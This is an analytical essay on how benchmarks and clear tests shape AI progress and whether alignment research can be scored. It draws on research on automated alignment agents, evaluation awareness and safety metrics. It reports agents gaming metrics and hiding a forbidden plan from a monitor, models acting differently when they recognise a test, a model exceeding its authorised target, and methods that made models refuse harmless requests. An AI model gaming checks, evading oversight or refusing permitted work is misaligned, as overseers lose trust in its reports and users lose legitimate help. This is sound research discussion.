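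Data from inside the companies suggest that horizons for real work are both shorter and growing more slowly than benchmarks imply. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared published horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Naam's conversion from scores to horizons is rough, and critics have questioned it, but a gap of more than 30 times is still hard to dismiss. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring clearly defined tasks because a machine has to mark them.

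### Rival explanations

Computing power is the obvious alternative to both explanations, since every field got faster machines each decade. It explains the timing of progress well, as the histories of chess programs and GPT-3 show, but it explains less about why some fields are ahead of others at a given moment. Much the same models are now tested on programming, science and computer use.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide a cleaner comparison of this kind. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, using the same software throughout. Differences between benchmarks accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores. The models, and the training and budgets behind them, were the same for every benchmark, and nearly all the benchmarks had an automatic test. Models had come close to solving programming contests and were improving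 quickly at fixing faults in large bodies of code, but still found it hard to make existing software run faster. These differences seem to reflect raw difficulty, although companies may also have trained more for some kinds of programming than for others.

Some tasks seemed difficult because they were badly defined. When Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidate tasks, the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One programming task required exact strings that weren't in its instructions, so a correct program failed. In four tasks from another benchmark, the test waited for simulated events that never occurred. A low score can therefore come from an unfair test as well as from a hard problem, and benchmark scores alone don't distinguish the two.

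Data is harder to separate from difficulty, because needing more data is part of what makes a problem hard. But the amount of data that already exists is a historical accident. People put enormous amounts of text and code online for their own reasons, but they seldom recorded the commands that move a robot's fingers. Progress can therefore be much faster on one problem than on another that needs just as much data. The available data may also have favoured programming over computer use, since programmers publish their code but office workers do not record and share their mouse movements.

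In some of these fields, a clear test helped attract money. DARPA could defend a speech programme whose error rate fell every year, and the desert race drew new teams with a prize that anyone could see them win. Funding was then one of the ways the test sped up the field, so subtracting its effect would make the test look less useful than it was. In other cases the money came for separate reasons. Companies would have wanted AI to write code even if code were hard to check, because programmers are expensive. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured probably comes from both clear tests and money that would have arrived without them, and its data cannot show how much each contributed.

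The choice of what to benchmark also introduces bias. A test on which every system scores zero is of little use for comparing them, so designers tend to pick problems that current systems can nearly solve. METR thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks for fields in which they expect progress within months. Researchers who then see rapid progress may credit the benchmark, when its designers had only predicted the progress correctly. People also remember only some benchmarks, and that selection happens after the results are known. Of the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues examined, 13 were largely solved, with top scores above 90%. A fair estimate of a benchmark's effect on a field would have to include forgotten benchmarks as well as remembered ones, and compare both with similar problems that had no benchmark.

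Causation may also run the other way, with progress making a problem definable. AlphaProof could train on millions of formal problems only because a language model could translate ordinary ones into Lean. A reward model can score a chatbot's answers because it is a language model that can interpret them, and the automatic translation metrics that now best match human ratings are language models too. None of these tests could have existed twenty years ago, however clearly researchers had thought about the goal. Speech and translation partly fit this account, because their successful statistical methods were more than ten years old when shared automatic scores were introduced.

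Exact tests do not always follow progress. Chess and formal proof had them before any program could do much with either, and DARPA set the rules of its desert race before any vehicle could finish the course. The race probably worked because most of the sensors, computers and software already existed, so the problem was only slightly out of reach. An equally clear prize for a robot that keeps house would have produced no winner in 2005.

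## Whether alignment research has a well-defined problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are hard to supervise. Nobody could yet write the rules for a prize for solving this problem. The judges would have to settle whose intentions count, then find a way to check that a system follows them and doesn't just behave well while being watched. Researchers disagree about whether the lack of such rules is holding the field back. Some want to define the problem more clearly first, others want better metrics, and pessimists suspect that the problem is too hard for either to help much.

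### The argument from chess

The argument for clarifying the problem first comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. In *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), its director, Nate Soares, compared alignment with chess before computers. He recounted how Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836 about a supposed chess-playing machine called the Mechanical Turk, correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But Poe also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess player can choose among many moves. Poe could not have started on a chess program, however fast his computer, because he lacked the idea of searching through moves and replies. Shannon supplied that idea in 1950 with a procedure that was far too slow to run but gave programmers something to approximate.

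Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls a procedure like Shannon's an unbounded solution, meaning a program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer. In *Unbounded analysis* he argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with a real machine. He and Soares thought alignment was still at Poe's stage, without even an unbounded solution.

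Soares's example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an exact definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), so the example avoids any dispute about values. One way to write the program is to attach a box that gives out a score for diamonds, and have the program choose actions it predicts will raise the score. If the program can tamper with the box, though, its best plan is probably to open the box and set the score to the maximum. To avoid this, the program would have to find the diamonds in its own predictions, and still recognise them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computation.

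In McCarthy's terms, Soares was describing a problem that is not well-defined. If somebody had a mechanical test for aligned programs, a blind search through all possible programs would eventually find one, provided one exists. That search would be an unbounded solution, so if nobody knows an unbounded solution, nobody has such a test.

Speech recognition and translation seem to count against the need for this kind of clarity, since both fields progressed without it. Soares answered this by conceding that brute force could solve vision and language problems, given an indestructible box that scored the answers. This describes speech recognition fairly well, because the word error rate works much like such a box. It fits translation badly, because that field had only flawed metrics, and conversation research had even less to score answers with. These fields still produced very useful systems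 without an unbounded solution or a correct scoring rule.

Language models also weaken the diamond example. They learned from text what people mean by "diamond", without anyone writing down a definition that would still apply under a new theory of physics. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar point about values in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He had once expected to align agents that had learned only to win games and knew nothing about people, whereas language models start with detailed knowledge of human preferences. But a model may not act on that knowledge; for example, a chatbot can describe flattery accurately and still flatter its users.

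The histories are weaker evidence against MIRI's claim about confidence. Translation systems could be wrong for decades without doing much harm, while Soares was writing about machines smarter than people, which he wanted to understand before anyone switched them on. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One design turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. It would have failed in a room with no computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this danger, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

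Yudkowsky took the argument further in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. Its characters live in a world with aircraft but without Newton's laws. An engineer plans to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it and steering on the way. A mathematician, Beth, would rather work out how an ideal cannonball could circle an Earth with no atmosphere. She doesn't expect anyone to reach the Moon by cannon, but she argues that people who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody has solved it.

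The dialogue explains the view well but gives no evidence that alignment resembles rocketry before Newton. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but left many other problems. Yudkowsky himself lists ways unbounded analysis can go wrong. Mistakes last longer because nobody can run the program, and a researcher may simplify away the confusing part. Researchers spent about nine years on one of MIRI's central problems, how an AI system could build a successor that keeps its goals, and worked only on paper. MIRI's leaders later judged that their own research had largely failed, and the institute turned to policy and public communication. The problem may have been too hard or the approach wrong, and the programme had no score that researchers could have used to tell which.

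### The case for metrics first

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of machine learning. In the 1980s many computer vision researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on the geometry of images. The large gains came later, from networks trained on labelled photographs and compared on shared tests. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that work on a new problem should start by defining a good metric, preferably an automatic one that can detect small improvements. They also recommended looking for small problems that keep the important features of a large one. Test data can also outlast methods. Deep learning made most older techniques for vision and language obsolete, but researchers could still use the data sets.

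Nguyen gives this view some support. He notes that AI has advanced quickly even though researchers still dispute what "intelligence" and "understanding" mean. He also suggests that AI systems are still poor at learning continually over long periods partly because nobody has built a strong benchmark for it.

The speech and translation histories fit the metrics-first view better than they fit MIRI's. But theorem proving had a perfect test for decades, and the test helped little because programs so rarely succeeded at anything important. Leike's version of the argument allows for this. He says a problem becomes much more tractable once researchers have both a basic system that works at least a little and a proxy measure that shows whether a change has improved it. Alignment had neither when Soares wrote. Since then, language models that mostly follow instructions have provided the working system,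 and human preference ratings have provided a first proxy. Theoretical alignment work still has no comparable measure. Leike says the best one available is whether other researchers think somebody has made progress, and they largely disagree about that.

Proxy validity is a greater worry. Machine translation could progress despite bad metrics because bilingual readers kept checking the output. The equivalent check for an alignment score would be whether high-scoring systems behave well in the situations that matter most, which may not have arisen yet. Nguyen points out that nobody has a generally reliable way to tell when a new situation differs so much from the training data that a neural network may fail. A safety benchmark may therefore resemble the super-resolution tests that used artificially shrunken photographs, in that researchers can make real progress on the test without knowing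 how much of it will carry over to real use.

### When harder also means harder to check

Sammy Martin's alignment difficulty scale, introduced in 2023 and revised the next year, starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard alignment is. It has ten levels, and each describes a world in which a particular set of techniques would be enough. They fall into three broad groups:

| Levels | What would align a system | What would show that it had worked |
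|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training with careful feedback | Standard tests, such as whether the system tells the truth and refuses dangerous requests |
| 4–7 | Supervision with AI help, tools for reading a model's internal workings, and contained experiments | Realistic tests designed to catch a system that hides what it is doing |
| 8–10 | New theory, or nothing at all | Perhaps nothing: even long simulations and internal probes could give false reassurance |

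Martin argues that each step up the scale is harder both to take and to confirm. If he is right, alignment is quite unlike board games, where Go was far harder than checkers but no harder to score. Translation and driving are closer to alignment, because their systems became harder to check as they improved, but neither field had to deal with a system that hides its faults. At the middle levels of the scale, a system that conceals bad behaviour gets the same high score as one that has none. Weak techniques could then make matters worse by removing the visible signs of bad behaviour without removing its cause.

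Martin's scale ties problem definition to raw difficulty, and for alignment the two explanations may be impossible to separate. But part of this link comes from how the scale is built. Martin ranks the levels largely by how much supervision they require, so checking necessarily gets harder at higher levels. The scale clarifies what people disagree about, but it can't show that the real problem is structured this way. When Martin revised it in 2024, failures from level 4 upwards had appeared only in deliberate demonstrations.

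In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa argues that difficulty matters less than people tend to assume. He defines tractability as the share of a problem that people can expect to solve by doubling the resources they spend on it. If that share is 10% for a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or 1,024 times the resources, for the same result. Kwa thought that few solvable problems are that intractable. He guessed that even for the Riemann hypothesis, a thousand times the effort would give people a much better than 10% chance of solving it, and that guess has held up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, is similarly hopeful about effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

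Kwa made an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation, which nobody works on because nothing in known physics suggests where to start. One reader suggested that alignment might be such a problem, estimating that researchers had spent at least 100,000 hours on it without agreeing on a solution. Another quoted a colleague of Yudkowsky's as saying that MIRI saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. On this reading, MIRI and Leike disagree more about whether anyone knows what work to do than about how much work alignment needs.

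### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike's plan is to hand most of the work to AI. People would build a system about as good as they are at alignment research and check what it produces, instead of having to align a superintelligence themselves. The plan depends on alignment research being easier to judge than to do.

He argues this is true in most fields. A football crowd can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to make one. Employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. His best example is a test of peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. When two committees separately judged the same papers, they still made the same decision 77% of the time.

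The conference rejects most papers, so committees can agree often without judging well. If each accepted 22.5% of papers at random, they would agree on 0.225² + 0.775², or about 65% of them, compared with the actual 77%. In a 2014 run of the same experiment, one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted, where random choice would have given 77.5%. Reviewers can clearly detect something in 12 hours, but they are much less reliable at picking out the best work than the 77% agreement suggests.

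Leike's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers are in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't persuade others to use it.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from consumer goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't know exactly what they want or what to look for. They may not learn much even from failure. If a hundred people each build one part of an expensive product and it fails, a worker may have no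 way to find out whether his own part was at fault.

Commenters objected that buyers only need something better than they could make themselves, and that most of civilisation depends on trusting other people's work. Leike and Wentworth could both be right about shopping, since comparing two phones is easier than finding everything wrong with either. Alignment resembles the first task if a research result only has to improve on the last one, and the second if it has to be free of serious flaws.

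Paul Christiano, whose views Wentworth was disputing, replies that an AI assistant can help the person checking. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but once the assistant points to one, confirming it is usually easy. A reviewer can also send back anything too convoluted to follow. Wentworth answers that confirming one flaw after another never shows that none are left. A formal proof can show this when the claim is precise, but nobody knows how to state "this system is aligned" precisely enough to prove it.

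Optimisation pressure makes checking harder still. A commenter on Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that a system trained to produce proposals that reviewers like will also learn to produce proposals that fool them. Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to judge. For example, someone can plant a hidden fault in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would miss it. He still thinks a proxy measure can be worth optimising for a while, even if it will eventually fail.

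The philosopher Joe Carlsmith narrows the dispute in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* by saying that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. He is most optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal methods can check, and he hopes the results will help people judge the more conceptual work. This seems the most reasonable position, and it matches what happened in mathematics, where AI systems produced checkable proofs while mathematicians still argued over what counted as understanding. But it leaves the hardest part until last. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. He thought automated research might not depend on such tasks, because researchers had found ways to measure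 several parts of the field.

A commenter on that post raised a problem that better scores would not fix. People trust science partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to share the same blind spots, and their judgement calls will affect every piece of code and every choice of what to plot. Agreement among a thousand copies could then be little stronger as evidence than one copy's opinion.

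### Where the older fields are a poor guide

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, whereas a speech recogniser works the same way whether a recording comes from an evaluator or a customer. This problem differs from a bad metric such as BLEU, which missed translation errors that any bilingual reader could find in the same text. If a model behaves badly only when it detects no sign of being observed, its test answers contain no evidence of that behaviour.

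The main reply is that researchers can look inside the model. Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers used measurements of the models' internals to estimate how much awareness of testing had affected their results, and he judged the effect small compared with the improvement in the models' behaviour. He couldn't vouch for other companies. But developers remove the misbehaviour they can see, so models would look better over time even if hidden misbehaviour remained. Internal measurements help with this problem only to the extent that they detect what the tests miss.

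Alignment researchers may also be unable to repeat a failed trial. Sandstorm's team could return to the desert the next year, but Soares and Yudkowsky fear that the first serious failure of a superhuman system could leave no chance to try again. Even the rate of a rare disaster would be hard to measure. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that a model causes a disaster less than once in a billion requests would need about three billion requests without one, by the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to driving. The Alignment Research Center (unrelated to ARC Prize) hopes to avoid this counting by using the structure of what a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail, without having to observe a single failure. So far this is more of a research plan than a tool.

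Optimists reply that there will be many trials before the one that matters. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt because engineers had already tested most of what it relied on. The *Sharp left turn discourse*, a debate about whether AI could suddenly become so capable that the methods keeping it aligned stop working, is partly about how smoothly abilities improve. If they improve gradually, developers can learn from each generation before building the next.

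Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned, but he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the problem is still unsolved for future models. People can still read and understand most of what today's models do, so success with them is weak evidence about models whose work nobody can follow. A commenter on Hubinger's post answered that well-behaved current models can monitor their successors. This would work if each model could catch the next one's faults, which raises the same question about judging and producing. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, takes a middle view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). By several measures, models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but in his view not by enough to match the higher stakes.

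Finally, people disagree about the goal. Some definitions of alignment refer to the user's intentions, others to the developer's, and others to human values in general. These can conflict, as when a user wants help with something harmful. In the older fields of translation and conversation, people could agree on many comparisons without agreeing on a definition of success. The same is true of alignment, where hardly anyone wants a system that lies to its developers or sabotages their code. This kind of agreement is enough to start work on many failures, but it doesn't help when a system does exactly what one group intends and another group opposes. Measurement can't settle that dispute because it is about who should decide.

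## What happened when alignment problems were given scores

Researchers can score many specific ways AI systems misbehave, though nobody can score alignment as a whole. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten such failures and had AI agents try to reduce them. Their study is the most direct evidence so far of how scoring problems affects alignment research.

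The ten failures include sycophancy, deception, made-up claims and two security failures: jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a harmful request worded to get around a model's safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document the model reads.

### Scoring ten failures

Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score a new training method had closed:

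c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. Suppose a model starts at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three benchmarks. One method raises the scores to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, which closes half the gap to 1 on each, so its geometric mean is 0.5. Another raises the first two scores to 0.94 and 0.95 but leaves the third at 0.6, so its fractions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Its ordinary average is higher than the first method's, at 0.6, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero.

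Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard, much as the speech laboratories compared results under the common task method. In one test on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the gap when the agents could not see one another's results. But Chen and colleagues ran that comparison only once, and scores from repeated runs differed by more than this drop.

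The researchers took several precautions against gaming. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and nobody told them that there was another, held-out benchmark. A monitoring model read the code for each method and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers also disqualified methods that badly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following.

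Another monitor read the agents' logs afterwards and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods were included in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

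### Whether the gains carried over

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced nearly every failure under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

The improvement varied widely between problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but their best method for sycophancy closed only 26%. Scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. The ability check did not flag them because it could only detect drops of more than about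 11 to 13 points.

The most useful result for comparing alignment with older fields comes from a side experiment in which agents optimised a single benchmark. On prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, also made large gains, almost none of which transferred. Some of their methods simply taught the model to refuse, and one model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

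Refusing requests was also the easiest way to cheat the broader scores. In week-long runs on two larger models, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The top submission for the smaller model scored 48 points, but Chen and colleagues rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 22. Without the refusal check, they would have reported more than twice as much progress.

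Optimising the main score for longer may also eventually stop helping. On Petri's scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The agents' further gains on the main score beyond the middle method therefore made no measurable difference to the audit. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and models this small may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

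### Agents against human researchers

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The geometric mean probably widened the gap, because an idea that failed on one benchmark scored zero overall, and an agent could see which benchmark was lagging and fix the problem. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

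Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that fast feedback mattered more than a good starting idea, at least for problems like these. The result also fits Reddy's account of speech recognition, in which nobody could judge a design decision without testing it in a complete system.

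The agents could also work on a model close to their own strength. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's safety score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for a high score on the same audit that produced the 65%.

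### Scores for oversight and interpretability

An earlier project gave a score to a harder problem, the oversight of stronger models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

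PGR = (P − W) / (S − W)

W is the weak supervisor's score, S is the score of a strong model trained on correct answers, and P is the score of the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that nine agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. This is close to perfect as an optimisation result, but calculating the score S requires the correct answers, which researchers have only because they chose a task that people can already check. Nobody would have the correct answers for the systems that the experiment is meant to represent.

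Scores have also been imperfect proxies in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Many researchers have used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The usual scores measured how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the original activity from those few features. In *SAEBench* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders on a wider set of measures and found that those with better usual scores were not reliably more useful in practice. One design that did slightly worse on the usual scores was much better at separating concepts.

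Even an expert watching a single run can miss a problem with the score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts to automate research at the organisation Arcadia Impact. In one, a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. In another, the agents reached the metric's maximum almost at once and could not raise their score any further.

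### Judging research proposals

All these projects began after somebody had chosen the problem and how to score it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure a different skill, choosing what to work on. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research and had ten safety researchers score them from 1 to 5. The ten researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

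At first, other researchers agreed with a given preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that the rater felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another expert would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

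How much does 60% on 92 pairs show? If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would get at least 55 of 92 right about 4% of the time. With 19 guessing models, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or about 54%. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence that any model can do the task. The calculation is rough, because each model's score averages several versions of every question, which reduces the role of luck. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and showed a similar improvement when it scored proposals one at a time. That makes pure luck less likely, although both tests used the same proposals.

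The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the experts is better supported, with a standard error of about 7 points. But the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. If this overlap means the pairs carry only as much information as 46 independent ones, the standard error rises to nearly 10 points and the gap is no longer clearly different from zero.

Disagreement among the experts also limits what a perfect score would mean. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two experts each find it with probability a, making independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

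a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

which gives a ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. Anything the experts are wrong about together would count against a better judge.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The benchmark also does not show which proposals would have led to good research, because nobody carried them out.

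Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below half does not necessarily mean that a model judges worse than chance. Still, these scores are low for a generation of models that has settled famous conjectures, and METR also found recent models weak at judging arguments.

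*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgment with measurable outcomes, gave a very different result. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same for every model. The score measured how little computation a model needed to match the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

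The two tests measure different parts of judgment, so they don't contradict each other. In TasteVal, somebody has already picked the problem, and the experiments show whether a decision was good. But even here, the rate of progress depends heavily on the metric. The models' ability has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by computation saved, but every 14.6 months when measured by final performance on the same tasks.

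### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of a large set of models a single capability score, based on many ordinary benchmarks, and checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated very closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception, but scores on tests of social bias and of power-seeking in text games did not. When safety and capability scores rise together, a company can report progress on safety after only training a larger model.

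Researchers have since tried to build benchmarks that separate honesty from accuracy. MASK (Ren et al., 2025) uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say otherwise. It counts an answer as dishonest only if it contradicts that belief, so a model is not penalized for being mistaken. Larger models were not more honest on this measure.

Chen and colleagues used MASK for their work on deception, and their design deals with the problem in another way. They compared each model with itself before and after a short period of training. Its score for general knowledge stayed flat or rose in eight of the ten cases, and its ability to follow instructions got worse, so greater capability cannot explain why it became safer. (TASTE has the opposite problem to TruthfulQA, since much more capable models have brought no improvement.)

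Comparisons between a company's successive models are harder to interpret, because everything about the model changes at once. The published numbers can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of its answers with made-up claims, dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the launch post's first version. The rate for its predecessor dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. The new model's reported rate therefore went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth, though neither model had changed. OpenAI told Fortune it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of performance.

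### Models that recognise a test

The other threat to these scores is that a model may behave well because it has recognised an evaluation. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by showing models test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are far more capable, so they are probably better at this.

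There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the model also became more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that believing it was being tested made the model less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, and researchers cannot tell how much from the 0.4% figure.

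Chen and colleagues tried to keep their agents from exploiting this. In the week-long runs, a grader rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for signs that the model knew it was in an audit, and the researchers rejected any method that raised the rating. Both open models began at almost exactly 1, which shows that they rarely mentioned an audit. But a grader who reads only the conversation can't detect recognition that the model doesn't state.

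Companies now report such findings beside their safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to exceed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The drop is too large to dismiss, but as with driverless cars, a test without failures can't rule out rare ones. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

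### Which alignment tasks have a test

These studies make it possible to sort alignment tasks by the kind of test they have now:

| Test available | Example | How people score it | What the score may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | Ignoring known kinds of prompt injection | Check whether the model obeyed the planted instruction | New kinds of attack |
| Doubtful proxy | Training a strong model under a weak supervisor | Share of the performance gap recovered on questions with known answers | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answers |
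| Neither | Judging whether a system more capable than people is safe to release | Expert opinion, with no agreed score | Mistakes that the experts share |

Most of the work discussed here belongs in the middle row. Researchers can score deception, sycophancy and interpretability with little effort, but they cannot be sure the scores will hold in new situations. Even prompt injection belongs in the top row only for attacks that somebody has already collected. A task can move between rows. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which would give researchers something to optimise much sooner.

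Fixes for some failures would be slow to test even if the score measured those failures perfectly. An agent in the main experiments could try a new method after about half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, five agents, each running one trial at a time, would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Robotics researchers have long had this problem, and Chen and colleagues worry that it will make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

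Tasks in the bottom row are difficult because people disagree about things they can't yet observe. Baig and colleagues found that misreading explained 17% of their experts' disagreements about proposals, while another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but experiments on today's models can settle only some of the disputes about expectations.

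Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating these tasks could go wrong even if the AIs doing the research sabotage nothing. Developers would have to combine many research results into an overall judgment that the next system is safe. If people and AI reviewers overlook the same errors, developers could be confident that they had aligned that system when they had not.
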